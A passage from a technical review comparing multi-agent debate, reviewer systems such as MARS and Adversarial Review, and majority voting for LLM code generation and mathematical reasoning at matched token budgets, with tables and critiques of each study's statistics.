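A system can also try to decide in advance whether a problem needs a debate. *Adaptive Confidence Gating in Multi-Agent Collaboration for Efficient and Optimized Code Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, January 2026) describes such a system for Pangu-1B, a model with a billion parameters. Three copies of the model take the roles of user, technical lead and tester. Each writes a plan and rates its confidence from 0 to 100. If the average exceeds 95, the system skips the debate. Otherwise the copies read one another's plans and revise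 them, with at most three rounds in all. Another call merges the plans, and the model then writes the program and debugs it on the sample tests.

The next table compares this system with a single attempt and with MapCoder, an earlier multi-agent system that plans and debugs programs. The calls and tokens are averages per HumanEval exercise.

| Method | HumanEval | MBPP | Calls | Tokens read | Tokens written |
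|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 59.2% | 28.5% | 1 | 140 | 1,900 |
| MapCoder | 61.6% | 65.5% | 12.5 | 9,400 | 11,200 |
| Confidence-gated system | 70.1% | 63.2% | 8.1 | 29,700 | 12,400 |

The system made 35% fewer calls than MapCoder on HumanEval but used about twice as many tokens in total. It wrote as much text as six or seven single attempts, so a vote over six samples would have been a natural comparison, but Zhang and colleagues did not include one. When they tested the parts separately, adding debate alone to a single attempt raised the HumanEval score from 59.2% to 64.0%, and adding debugging with a reviewer alone raised it to 67.1%. Adding debate to the debugging gained another three points, or five exercises.

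These results do not show whether the confidence rule works, because the experiments never varied or removed it. A run without debate needs three plans, three confidence ratings, a merged plan and a program. If each rating takes a separate call, that makes eight calls, so the average of 8.1 would mean that debates were rare.

Self-reported confidence is also a doubtful guide to difficulty. Du and colleagues found that agents reported high confidence even on questions where their answers differed. Calibrating the ratings may help a little. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes an experiment in which weighting votes by calibrated confidence did slightly better than weighting them by raw confidence or leaving them unweighted.

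### Debate on contest problems

Chen, Du and colleagues tested DebateCoder on APPS and CodeContests, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on one side and GPT-4o-mini on the other, and scored each side's program separately. They also tested an ordinary debate in which a moderator chooses the answer and no code is run. The table shows the percentage of CodeContests problems solved. The basic group has just over 100 problems and the advanced group about 60. LDB is a debugging method that checks a program's intermediate values as it runs.

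| Method | Claude, basic | Claude, advanced | GPT-4o-mini, basic | GPT-4o-mini, advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 37.5 | 25.8 | 18.3 | 12.5 |
| Ordinary debate | 39.1 | 31.9 | 21.6 | 14.1 |
| CodeT | 45.2 | 41.9 | 31.7 | 25.0 |
| LDB | 53.2 | 44.2 | 20.9 | 16.3 |
| DebateCoder | 56.2 | 46.9 | 38.6 | 25.0 |

In all four columns, ordinary debate did worse than CodeT, which samples programs and checks them against generated tests. DebateCoder did much better than ordinary debate, which fits the idea that debate needs evidence from running the programs. Its lead over the next-best method was smaller, about three points for Claude on the basic problems. GPT-4o-mini finished about where Claude had started, so part of its gain may have come from reading a stronger model's code, but that cannot explain Claude's gain. Claude did worse debating a copy of itself than debating GPT-4o-mini,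 even though the copy was the stronger opponent.

On introductory APPS problems, most of Claude's improvement came by the end of the first round of debate. Its first programs passed 64.6% of the scoring tests on average. Repair on the sample tests, before any debate, raised this to 72.6%. One round of debate raised it to 78.2%, and six rounds to 79.3%. Debates on APPS stopped after an average of 1.5 to 2 rounds, depending on difficulty.

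The stopping rule would not be available in a contest, however, because DebateCoder used half of each problem's full test set to decide when to stop and whether to keep a revision. It used the other half to score the result. The published scores are the best of three runs. Chen, Du and colleagues give no token counts, but if each step takes one call, two rounds take 22 calls across the two models. They tested a version that picks the best of several independent programs, but did not match its compute to the debate's.

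*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also uses contest problems (976 of them), but its debates evaluate a finished answer instead of producing a new program. A proposer and a critic argue about the answer, and a judge then decides whether it is correct.

No published study appears to compare debate with independent sampling on contest problems at equal cost. The nearest evidence is *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (Dong and Shigida, 2026), which compared repeated sampling with an agent that could write, run and debug code in a terminal. Several models were tested on 216 Codeforces problems, with a budget of up to $2 per problem. Sampling solved more problems for the same money and for the same number of model calls, and it still solved more when the agent's budget was divided among three independent runs. However, none of the agents debated, and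 a problem counted as solved if any attempt was accepted, so sampling didn't need a way to choose among its answers.

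## Do separate reviewers do better than self-criticism?

A review system avoids much of the computation that debate requires because only one agent writes the answer and the others comment on it. Self-Refine also has one author, but a mistaken critique goes straight to the refiner. With separate reviewers, one may notice an error that another misses, and an additional agent can reject a bad objection before the author acts on it.

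### How the review system MARS works

In MARS, the author agent's answer goes to independent reviewers and then to a meta-reviewer, and the cycle repeats until the meta-reviewer accepts or the rounds run out. Each role is a separate call, usually to the same model. In Wang and colleagues' prompts, a reviewer rates its confidence from 1 to 5 and must name the errors if it rejects the answer. The meta-reviewer also considers the question, and if it rejects the answer, it sends back suggestions and the answer it recommends. The author agent then decides whether to revise, with instructions to change its answer only if it strongly agrees with the meta-reviewer.

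Models tend to overstate their confidence when asked for a number. MARS therefore also computes a score from the probabilities that the model gave to the N tokens of a review:

$$\text{Conf} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log P(t_k)\right)$$

The score is the geometric mean of the review's token probabilities, so a three-token review with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 scores 0.71. The meta-reviewer is prompted to trust reviews that score above 0.8 and to be sceptical of those below 0.6. But the score measures how predictable the wording was, so a fluent review with a false objection can still score highly.

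On multiple-choice questions, each MARS reviewer must pick an option and mark the author right if the two options match. Each review therefore contains a second answer to the question, and MARS works partly as a vote, except that the meta-reviewer decides the result instead of a count. Reviewers cannot check a program by matching it against their own, because two correct programs can be written very differently.

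### The original tests

Wang and colleagues tested five models on graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions and school mathematics, with one round of revision. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's results on two of the three sets. In self-reflection, the model reviews and revises its own answer.

| Method | GPQA | Tokens | School mathematics | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 43.3% | 677 | 96.0% | 384 |
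| Self-reflection | 37.7% | 1,597 | 92.3% | 894 |
| Self-consistency | 40.7% | 2,910 | 97.0% | 1,548 |
| Debate | 47.5% | 17,083 | 97.7% | 7,440 |
| MARS | 48.3% | 7,903 | 98.0% | 3,389 |

MARS, which uses separate reviewers, beat self-reflection in all 15 combinations of model and question set, but used three to six times as many tokens. Self-reflection did worse than a single attempt in 10 of them. MARS scored higher than debate in 12 combinations, using about half as many tokens.

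MARS's advantage over self-consistency is less certain. MARS led in 14 of the 15 combinations, but by only two points on average, and it used roughly two to three times as many tokens. On GPQA, GPT-4o-mini used nearly 12 times as many tokens with MARS as in a single attempt, and about four times as many with self-consistency. Wang and colleagues did not test self-consistency with more samples.

The individual scores are also noisy. Each is an average over three runs of 100 questions, so a GPQA score has a standard error of about three points, or more if the runs shared questions. Noise may be why self-consistency scored below a single attempt on GPQA. The token totals probably include the text that the agents read as well as what they wrote, because debate used 25 times as many tokens as a single attempt, far more than a few agents would write in two rounds.

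Accuracy on GPQA depended more on which model was the author than on which models reviewed its work. With GPT-3.5 as the author, accuracy ranged from 35.3% to 39.0%, and was highest when Mixtral 8x22B, a stronger model, filled all the reviewing roles. With Mixtral as the author, it ranged from 41.7% to 46.4%, and was highest when GPT-3.5 filled all the reviewing roles. That last result could easily be luck with samples this small, though Wang and colleagues see an unexpected synergy in it.

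Wang and colleagues also tried telling reviewers to be conservative or aggressive, which lowered the score in 11 of the 15 combinations. Aggressive reviewers criticised correct answers, which sometimes led the meta-reviewer to reject them. Wang and colleagues list this over-correction among the system's weaknesses. They instruct the author agent to stand by an answer it believes in, but over-correction can still happen.

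### Adversarial Review

Qiu and Gill object that MARS gives a reviewer no chance to answer a challenge. Their alternative, Adversarial Review, works in two loops and has an author, a reviewer and a critic that checks the review.

The program does not change during the inner loop. The reviewer looks for bugs, and the critic then checks whether each reported bug is real and whether the reviewer missed any. If the critic disagrees with the review, the reviewer writes a new one, and this repeats until they agree or reach five rounds.

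In the outer loop, the author edits the program to address the agreed review, then a new inner loop begins. The process ends only when the reviewer finds no flaws on its first reading and the critic immediately agrees.

The critic can help correct the reviewer's mistakes, as two programs from the earlier voting example show. If the reviewer approves program D, which fails when every number is negative, the critic can point out this case and the reviewer can add it to the review. If the reviewer objects to the starting value of −1,000,000,000 in program B, although the program is correct, the critic can answer that no possible sum is lower and the reviewer can withdraw the objection.

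B is correct, but the author could still break it. Because the critic disagreed at first, the stopping rule sends B back to the author even if the final review lists no flaws. The author is then prompted to rewrite the whole program to address the review. A careful author would return B unchanged, but another rewrite could introduce a bug.

### Six methods on 105 contest problems

Qiu and Gill compared six methods on LiveCodeBench, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role. The counts for all 105 problems and for the 48 not labelled hard can be calculated from the published percentages.

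| Method | Agents | All 105 problems | 57 hard problems | Other 48 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 1 | 81 (77%) | 35 (61%) | 46 |
| Self-Refine | 1 | 81 (77%) | 35 (61%) | 46 |
| One reviewer | 2 | 81 (77%) | 36 (63%) | 45 |
| Two reviewers | 3 | 79 (75%) | 34 (60%) | 45 |
| MARS | 5 | 86 (82%) | 39 (68%) | 47 |
| Adversarial Review | 3 | 91 (87%) | 43 (75%) | 48 |

One or two separate reviewers did no better than self-criticism. Only the two systems that check the reviews before the author sees them scored higher, which fits the idea that false objections were the problem. Nearly all the difference came from the hard problems, since a single attempt had already solved 46 of the other 48.

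The ranking at the top is uncertain because Adversarial Review solved only five more problems than MARS. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about five percentage points, as large as the difference. Both methods ran on the same problems, so a paired test, which counts only the problems where they differed, could be more sensitive. Qiu and Gill do not report those counts, but even in the most favourable case, where Adversarial Review solved everything MARS solved and five more, two equally good methods would produce a split that uneven about 6% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold for significance.

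The ten-problem lead over a single attempt is better evidence. It would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level if Adversarial Review failed on no more than five problems that the single attempt solved. But Qiu and Gill designed each method after seeing how the previous one scored on these problems, so the final design may work better on this set than on new problems.

The text of Qiu and Gill's paper also doesn't match its table. In the text, MARS scores 85% overall and solves 43 hard problems, which would leave Adversarial Review ahead by only two problems in total and by none on the hard ones. The table is probably right, because the same passage puts MARS five points above a single attempt and three hard problems above the single reviewer, and both differences match the table. Repeated runs would show how stable the scores are, but Qiu and Gill report none, and their appendix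 contains only prompts.

Another problem with those prompts is that the Self-Refine critic's contains the program but not the problem statement, whereas the separate reviewers receive both. Unless the statement was still in the conversation, the self-critic had to guess what the program was meant to do. This version of MARS also omits the original's instruction that the author agent keep its answer when it disagrees with the reviewers, and instead requires it to rewrite the program to address their suggestions.

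### What three agents cost

Qiu and Gill emphasise that Adversarial Review beats MARS with fewer agents, but one agent can make many calls, so fewer agents may not mean a smaller budget. The next table uses the token counts and prices assumed in the earlier worked example.

| What happens | Calls | Tokens written | Tokens read | Price (US cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer and critic approve the first program | 3 | 1,800 | 3,900 | 2.6 |
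| They agree on a flaw, the author fixes it, and both approve | 6 | 3,600 | 9,200 | 5.4 |
| They argue for five rounds over the first program, before any edit | 11 | 5,000 | 33,500 | 11.7 |

Under the same assumptions, MARS costs 4.1 cents when it accepts the first program and 8.6 cents after one rejection. Adversarial Review can therefore be cheaper or more expensive than MARS, depending on how often the reviewer and the critic disagree. Qiu and Gill estimated token use on LiveCodeBench from the number of calls. They did log tokens on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, where Adversarial Review used about 4.5 times as many as a single attempt. It resolved 75.2% of the issues, compared with 72.6% for MARS and 71.6% for the single attempt.

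On the contest problems, a run with one fix writes as many tokens as three or four independent programs, and Qiu and Gill did not test whether a vote among that many programs would do as well. The contest experiment also doesn't show that the critic caused the improvement, because with a single reviewer the author edited once, whereas Adversarial Review can go through several rounds of review and editing. Testing one reviewer that repeats until it approves, with no critic, would separate the effect of the critic from that of the extra rounds.

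### Does it help to use a separate call or a different model?

Models seem worse at correcting errors in their own text. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted the same error either in a model's own reply or in the user's message. On average across 14 models, accuracy was 64.5% lower in relative terms when the error was in the model's reply. The effect was much smaller for natural errors. When Tsui presented models' own uncorrected mistakes as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. These tests used mathematics and factual questions. Self-Refine would also gain little from moving the draft out of the model's own reply, because its critic already receives the draft in a new prompt.

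*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviews more directly, using 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation text written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. It scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of reported errors that are real with the share of real errors that are reported. Claude scored 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the session where it had written the piece, a difference that could be due to chance.

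A different model helped more. Replacing one of Claude's two fresh reviews with one by GPT-5.4 raised the share of planted errors found from 42.7% to 56.7%. However, two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. On the ten pieces of code, Claude's fresh reviews had the higher F1, 40.7% against 37.2%. Song used an automatic rule to match the reports to the planted errors and did not check the matches by hand.

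*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test for contest programs, using 116 medium and hard LiveCodeBench problems. One model wrote a program, then a separate call to the same model or a different one read it and returned a final program, without running any code. Single attempts cost $0.19 per problem with GPT-5.5 and $0.23 with Claude Opus 4.7.

| Author | Reviewer | Before review | After review | Wrong programs fixed | Correct programs broken | Cost per problem |
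|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | $0.31 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | $0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | $0.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | $0.38 |

GPT-5.5 improved its own programs substantially, and the gain remains statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. This is the best result here for a separate reviewer that uses the same model. But some of the gain may not come from finding bugs. In at least one case, Claude's only fix to a GPT-5.5 program was to remove formatting marks that stopped the evaluator from reading it. Xiang and colleagues do not count how many fixes were of this kind.

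A reviewer that returns a whole program can also ignore the draft and solve the problem again. After Claude reviewed GPT-5.5's programs, 104 were correct, while Claude alone solved 106 for about half the price. Xiang and colleagues also did not compare GPT-5.5's self-review with a second independent program.

The last row shows that a weaker reviewer can make a strong author's programs worse. GPT-5.5 broke 13 of Claude's correct programs, and only 10 were wrong to begin with, so fixing all 10 would still have left a net loss. In one case, it replaced a working method for finding medians with a new one that failed. The prompt always asked for a final program, which may have encouraged rewriting. Xiang and colleagues suggest having the reviewer first decide whether to change anything.

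### False consensus

Adversarial Review depends on the reviewer and the critic reaching the right agreement. Qiu and Gill tested this on SWE-PRBench, where one model reviews proposed changes to real software and a second model compares the first model's comments with those of the human reviewers. They used 100 sets of changes and scored only the reviews, without editing any code.

| Method | F1 |
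|---|---|
| Adversarial Review | 0.457 |
| One reviewer | 0.495 |
| MARS | 0.501 |
| Two reviewers | 0.503 |
| Adversarial Review with labelled disagreement | 0.533 |

The method that had scored highest on contest problems came last among the original four. Qiu and Gill attribute this to false consensus, in which the agents agree without enough evidence. In one case, the reviewer reported a real bug and several doubtful concerns, and the critic accepted them all and added another. In another, the reviewer approved the code and the critic pointed out a real bug. The reviewer dismissed it without citing any code, the critic gave way, and the final review omitted the bug, which MARS caught.

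Their remedy changes only the prompts. The critic must now choose one of three labels:

- **Agree:** the reviewer keeps every reported bug.
- **Disagree with evidence:** the critic cites code that contradicts a reported bug, and the reviewer corrects or drops it.
- **Disagree with a concern:** the critic has doubts but no contradicting code. The reviewer must then cite code that confirms the bug or code that refutes it.

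F1 rose from 0.457 to 0.533. The rules suit the second case well, because a confident reply no longer decides the outcome. They do less for the first case, because a critic that accepts every doubtful concern can still choose "agree", and the reviewer then keeps all of those concerns.

The size of the gain is uncertain because Qiu and Gill wrote the new prompts after studying failures on the benchmark, then scored them on the same 100 sets of changes. The scoring is also imperfect. In *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) checked the judging model on only 30 comments, and its judgments matched an independent reading of the rules on 83% of them. Two different judges agreed on 79% of a larger sample.

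The scores are also hard to reconcile with Kumar's results. None of Kumar's eight models found more than 31% of the problems people had raised. At that rate, F1 could not exceed 0.47 even if every comment were right, yet four of the five scores in the table are higher. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among those eight models, may find more problems, and Qiu and Gill may also have counted matches more generously. More generous counting would not necessarily change the order of the methods.

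There is no evidence yet that labelled disagreement produces more correct programs. Qiu and Gill used the original prompts on both LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench Verified. On one SWE-bench issue, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called a certain function separately. The critic did not object that this was outside the request, so the author made the extra change, and the program failed its hidden tests. A single attempt with a smaller edit had passed.

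Debates can fail in a similar way. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) found that agents who agreed too readily ended disagreements before reaching a correct answer, and could make a debate less accurate than a single agent. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) treats this conformity as one of three causes of failure, along with sensitivity to extra text in the prompt and faulty ways of reaching a group decision.

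Asking agents to prioritize correctness may not be enough. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) tested a prompt that rewarded correctness over agreement, and agents abandoned correct answers about as often as they did without it. Qiu and Gill's labels go further by specifying what an agent must produce to settle a dispute.

### Asking reviewers for a failing input

A quotation from the code is still weak evidence, because another model has to judge whether it proves anything. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) found that models often rejected correct programs when they could not run tests. Asking them to explain the fault and propose a fix, much as MARS asks its reviewers to do, made these false rejections more common.

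For a contest program, the reviewer could instead supply an input on which the program fails. It could not reject program B this way, because B prints the correct sum for every valid list. The list −4 would be enough to reject D, as in the debate example.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, trained a reviewer called Arbiter to do this. It reads a problem and a program, runs its own tests, and returns a verdict, a diagnosis and code that generates a failing input. They evaluated it on 900 programs from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad, one-third of which were correct. The table covers the 630 programs for the harder problems. All three versions use the same 35-billion-parameter Qwen model.

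| Reviewer | Correct verdicts | Wrong programs broken by a valid input |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the code only | 64.6% | 21.7% |
| Can run code | 65.3% | 45.9% |
| Can run code, after training (Arbiter) | 84.5% | 79.4% |

Without training, the model's verdicts were no more accurate than those of a reviewer that rejected everything, even when the model could run code. Such a reviewer would be right about 67% of the time. Larger models did better from reading alone, with Claude Opus 4.8 reaching 82.4%.

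The training also shows why the evidence matters. When Deng and colleagues rewarded only correct verdicts, the model almost stopped running tests and its accuracy stayed below 60%. Most of the training programs were wrong, so rejection was usually a safe guess. They then gave 5% of the reward for a correct rejection and 75% for an input that broke the program.

Better reviews led to better programs in a test on the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics. GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, revised its programs after feedback. Its expected score was 334.6 points with the official judge's feedback and 385.5, enough for a gold medal, with Arbiter's. Both versions could make at most 50 official submissions per problem, but the Arbiter version also used computation to run Arbiter.

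## Which method wins when every generated token is counted?

The most careful comparisons at equal token budgets use mathematics and question answering, where each answer is a number or a letter and votes are easy to count. Voting on programs requires running them and comparing their outputs, and tests can expose their mistakes, so these results may not hold for code.

### An early comparison with a shared cap

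Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, gave each method the same limit per question, either 20 calls or 10,000 tokens, counting tokens both read and written. On five sets of questions, with models ranging from Mistral-7B to GPT-4, a vote over independent answers usually scored highest.

The debates had six agents and up to three rounds. The first round consisted of six independent answers, so debate and voting scored the same up to six calls. After that, debate improved more slowly than voting, and each round used more tokens because the agents had to read the earlier answers. The agents' answers also became less varied with each round.

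One exception was HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one document. Voting was competitive there but not clearly best. Another was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. Tree of Thoughts, a method that has the model rate partial solutions and continue from the most promising, beat voting by a wide margin with GPT-4, though only on a large budget. With GPT-3.5 it lost. Self-evaluation may therefore help when the model is good enough at judging its own work.

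Mirzaei objects that this study used only 100 questions per set and gave no margins of error. Mirzaei estimates the 95% margin on a difference at about 3 to 8 points, larger than many of the differences in dispute.

### Matching each method's own cost

Methods under a shared cap can still generate different numbers of tokens. Mirzaei avoided this problem by counting the tokens each method generated and comparing the method with a vote among answers that totalled the same number. The models were the 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Each answered 150 school word problems and 150 competition mathematics problems, and no method had access to the correct answers.

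Mirzaei had the model write 16 independent solutions to every question. To estimate the accuracy of a vote over N samples and the average number of tokens it uses, Mirzaei drew N of these solutions at random, took the most common answer, and repeated this 200 times. Mirzaei did this for several values of N from 1 to 16 and joined the results with straight lines to estimate accuracy at the token counts in between.

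For example, Self-Refine with the 7-billion-parameter model generated 1,374 tokens per school problem and scored 88.7%. One sample took 285 tokens, so the same number of tokens would cover about 4.8 samples. Linear interpolation between the scores for votes of four and six samples gives 92.3% at that token count, 3.6 points above Self-Refine.

Mirzaei tested seven methods on the two smaller models and four on the largest, for 36 comparisons in total. After a correction for testing several methods on the same questions, the method was reliably worse than the vote in ten comparisons and reliably better in none. Two of the ten were still reliably worse under a stricter correction across all 36 comparisons. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Self-Refine and debate, each beside a vote with the same number of generated tokens.

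| Model and questions | Self-Refine | Vote at that cost | Debate | Vote at that cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, school | 72.0 | 78.3 | 74.0 | 79.2 |
| 1.5 billion, competition | 47.3 | 53.6 | 49.3 | 54.9 |
| 3 billion, school | 83.3 | 88.1 | 86.7 | 89.0 |
| 3 billion, competition | 58.7 | 63.7 | 64.0 | 66.4 |
| 7 billion, school | 88.7 | 92.3 | not tested | |
| 7 billion, competition | 66.7 | 73.0 | not tested | |

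Self-Refine trailed in all six settings. At 7 billion parameters it trailed by 3.6 and 6.3 points, and both gaps were significant, as was the gap on school problems at 3 billion. In five of the six settings, it scored the same as a single attempt with no randomness in word choice, and in the sixth it scored 2.6 points lower. Three rounds of criticism used about five to six times as many tokens and never raised the score.

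Debate trailed the vote by 2.3 to 5.6 points, but none of these differences was significant after correction. On school problems at 3 billion parameters, the 95% interval ran from 6.5 points behind the vote to 1.7 ahead. A large advantage for debate is therefore unlikely in these settings, but a small one is still possible.

Another method, Reflexion, has the model check its own answer and retries only if the model marks it wrong. The smallest model marked all its first answers correct, although more than half of its answers to the competition problems were wrong, so Reflexion never retried. It used about as many tokens as one attempt and scored well for that number of tokens. When Mirzaei forced it to reflect and retry three times, it scored 4.2 to 10.1 points below the vote across the six settings. Review systems and debates with early stopping could fail in the same way, so their published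 results should include how often the extra rounds took place.

### Counting votes or choosing an answer

Best-of-N has the model write several solutions, eight in this case, and then judge which is best. Mirzaei instead took the most common answer from the same eight solutions, so any difference in results comes from how the answer is chosen.

| Model and questions | Model chooses | Votes counted | Difference |
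|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, school | 71.3% | 79.3% | −8.0 |
| 1.5 billion, competition | 46.7% | 58.0% | −11.3 |
| 3 billion, school | 84.0% | 89.3% | −5.3 |
| 3 billion, competition | 52.0% | 69.3% | −17.3 |
| 7 billion, school | 90.7% | 92.7% | −2.0 |
| 7 billion, competition | 71.3% | 72.7% | −1.3 |

Counting was significantly better for the two smaller models. At 7 billion parameters, the differences could easily be chance.

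The gap narrowed because the larger model agreed with the majority more often. On school problems, its choice differed from the majority answer on 8 questions, compared with 30 for the smallest model. Mirzaei found that when the two answers differed and exactly one was right, the model's choice was right in only 4% to 33% of cases, depending on the setting. It would need to be right in more than 50% of them to beat the majority vote. However, the scores at 7 billion parameters imply that there were only five such cases on school problems and six on competition problems. A larger model, or one trained to check answers, could do better.

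The limit of 1,024 tokens per call cut off some long solutions to the competition problems. A vote can still succeed if only some of its samples finish, but a method that produces one answer fails when that answer is cut off. Mirzaei therefore repeated the analysis on the 109 competition problems for which every method gave a readable answer at 7 billion parameters. Self-Refine's loss shrank from 6.3 points to 4.5 and was no longer significant. Best-of-N went from 2.4 points behind the vote with the same token budget to 2.7 points ahead, a significant lead. The 109 problems were mostly the shorter and easier ones, so neither analysis is clearly the right one. The finding that nothing beats the vote therefore depends partly on how the comparison treats unfinished answers.

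### What changes when reading counts too

Voting and best-of-N are the only methods for which Mirzaei could reconstruct the number of tokens read. Counting those tokens made best-of-N look worse, because the model must reread all eight solutions before choosing. On school problems with the smallest model, best-of-N trailed voting by 9.1 points instead of 7.7. On competition problems with the 3-billion-parameter model, it trailed by 16.8 points instead of 14.1. The two methods remained indistinguishable at 7 billion parameters.

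Self-Refine and debate also reread a lot of text, so counting input tokens too would allow the vote more samples on the same budget. The extra samples would add little accuracy because the voting curve is nearly flat by then. On school problems with the smallest model, the vote scored 79.2% when it generated as many tokens as debate and 80.9% with all 16 samples. Using all 16 would therefore widen its lead over debate only from 5.2 points to 6.9.

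### Evidence in favour of several agents

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, a student workshop paper at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). They tested 34 configurations, mainly with Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 multiple-choice questions.

Besides voting, Self-Refine and debate, the tests included mixture-of-agents, in which several copies of a model answer a question separately. In the next layer, each copy receives all of those answers and writes a new one. After the last layer, one more call combines the answers. The prompts do not grow from layer to layer, because each copy receives only the previous layer's answers.

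A single chain of reasoning scored 64.3%, and Self-Refine scored lower. The best voting setup, with ten samples, scored 68.7%. The best debate setup, with four agents and two rounds, scored 70.0%, and the best mixture-of-agents setup scored 71.4%. Wunderlich and colleagues recommend voting for budgets up to about three times that of a single chain.

They measured cost as estimated running time. By their formulas and hardware figures, writing a token takes about 12 times as long as reading one. Their measure is therefore close to Mirzaei's, which excludes reading, so the choice of measure probably does not explain why debate came out ahead.

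Chance might explain the leads over voting, which were 1.3 and 2.7 points, because each score has a margin of error of about three points. Wunderlich and colleagues also picked each method's best configuration using the same 1,000 questions. Debate and mixture-of-agents each have two settings to vary, while voting has only the number of samples, so those two methods had more opportunities for a lucky high score. The researchers respond that neighbouring configurations, a second benchmark and a smaller model showed similar patterns, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the whole result.

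In *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?*, a paper from the same workshop, Simhadri (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash as an agent that can call tools such as search. The token counts include everything the model read or wrote. The table shows the results on school mathematics.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 75.7% | 3,720 |
| One attempt, then one revision of the answer | 85.9% | 4,752 |
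| Vote among three attempts | 79.2% | 11,434 |
| Three attempts, combined by another call | 87.7% | 13,945 |

Here a single revision beat the vote with less than half the tokens, and having the model combine the answers also beat voting on them. This appears to contradict Mirzaei, but the score for one attempt is suspiciously low, given that the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B scored about 90% on problems from the same collection. The tool-using format may have caused the agent to lose answers it had worked out correctly, which a second reading could recover. If so, the gain is weak evidence that revision improves the reasoning itself.

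Reflexion scored highest on Simhadri's two tool-heavy tasks. On fact-checking, it reached 78.4%, against 63.3% for voting. But the experiment used the answer key to stop Reflexion as soon as its answer was correct, so its accuracy and token use both look better than they would in practice.

### Debate, voting and one long chain

Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, studied what happens when reading and writing share one token limit. Suppose each of n agents has a window of W tokens. The question takes q tokens, each message from another agent takes m, and a fixed overhead takes c. The room left for reasoning is

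$$g = W - q - (n-1)m - c$$

A voter reads no messages, so it has W − q − c tokens left however many other voters there are. The researchers estimate an agent's accuracy from its room to reason with the curve

$$p_{\max}\,\frac{g^{\kappa}}{g^{\kappa}+g_0^{\kappa}}$$

Here $p_{\max}$ is the accuracy with unlimited room, $g_0$ is the room at which the agent reaches half that accuracy, and κ sets how steeply accuracy rises. For Qwen2.5-7B on school mathematics, the reported values are $p_{\max}$ = 87.4%, $g_0$ = 256 and κ = 6.9.

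In a window of 1,200 tokens, with q = 128, m = 320 and c = 64, a voter has 1,008 tokens for reasoning, and the curve gives 87% accuracy. With three debaters, each has 368 tokens and 81% accuracy. A fourth debater would leave each with 48 tokens, too few for almost all of the problems.

Nguyen and colleagues compared debate with voting in 980 combinations of five models, four sets of questions, seven windows and seven group sizes. Voting did at least as well as debate in 93% of them and significantly better in 57%, while debate did significantly better in 0.5%. Both methods had the same window and number of agents, but each debater wrote two answers and each voter wrote one, so debate used more tokens for the same result when the two tied.

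The 93% figure depends heavily on which windows were tested, and these ranged from 1,200 to 6,500 tokens. At 1,200, voting led by an average of 42 points, largely because many debaters had almost no room to reason. In a longer test with Qwen2.5-7B on school mathematics, voting's lead was under one point at 6,000 tokens, and the methods remained indistinguishable up to 32,000.

Even when both models had plenty of room, reading another agent's answer raised the accuracy of individual Falcon3-7B agents by 2.3 and 4.1 points on two sets of questions, and lowered that of Qwen2.5-7B agents by 2.0 and 3.8. The average effect is roughly consistent with the martingale argument about debate, but the results also suggest that some models benefit from discussion.

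Nguyen and colleagues also compared debate with one long chain of reasoning, giving both the same budget of generated tokens. Debate led by 0.2 to 9.9 points in four tests. However, the single agent could write up to 8,192 tokens but typically reached an answer and stopped after 275 to 540. Voting among independent answers gave the same advantage as debate, so the benefit came from making several attempts, not from exchanging messages.

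In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) found that one agent usually matched or beat a group. They tested four reasoning models on questions that require combining several facts. Each system had the same cap on thinking tokens, which a group had to divide among its agents. The table shows average accuracy across the four models and two sets of questions.

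| Thinking tokens allowed | One agent | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% |

Debate led at 100 tokens, where the models barely reasoned, and nearly matched the single agent at 10,000. It was the strongest multi-agent design overall. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder question set, it beat the single agent at every cap from 500 tokens up.

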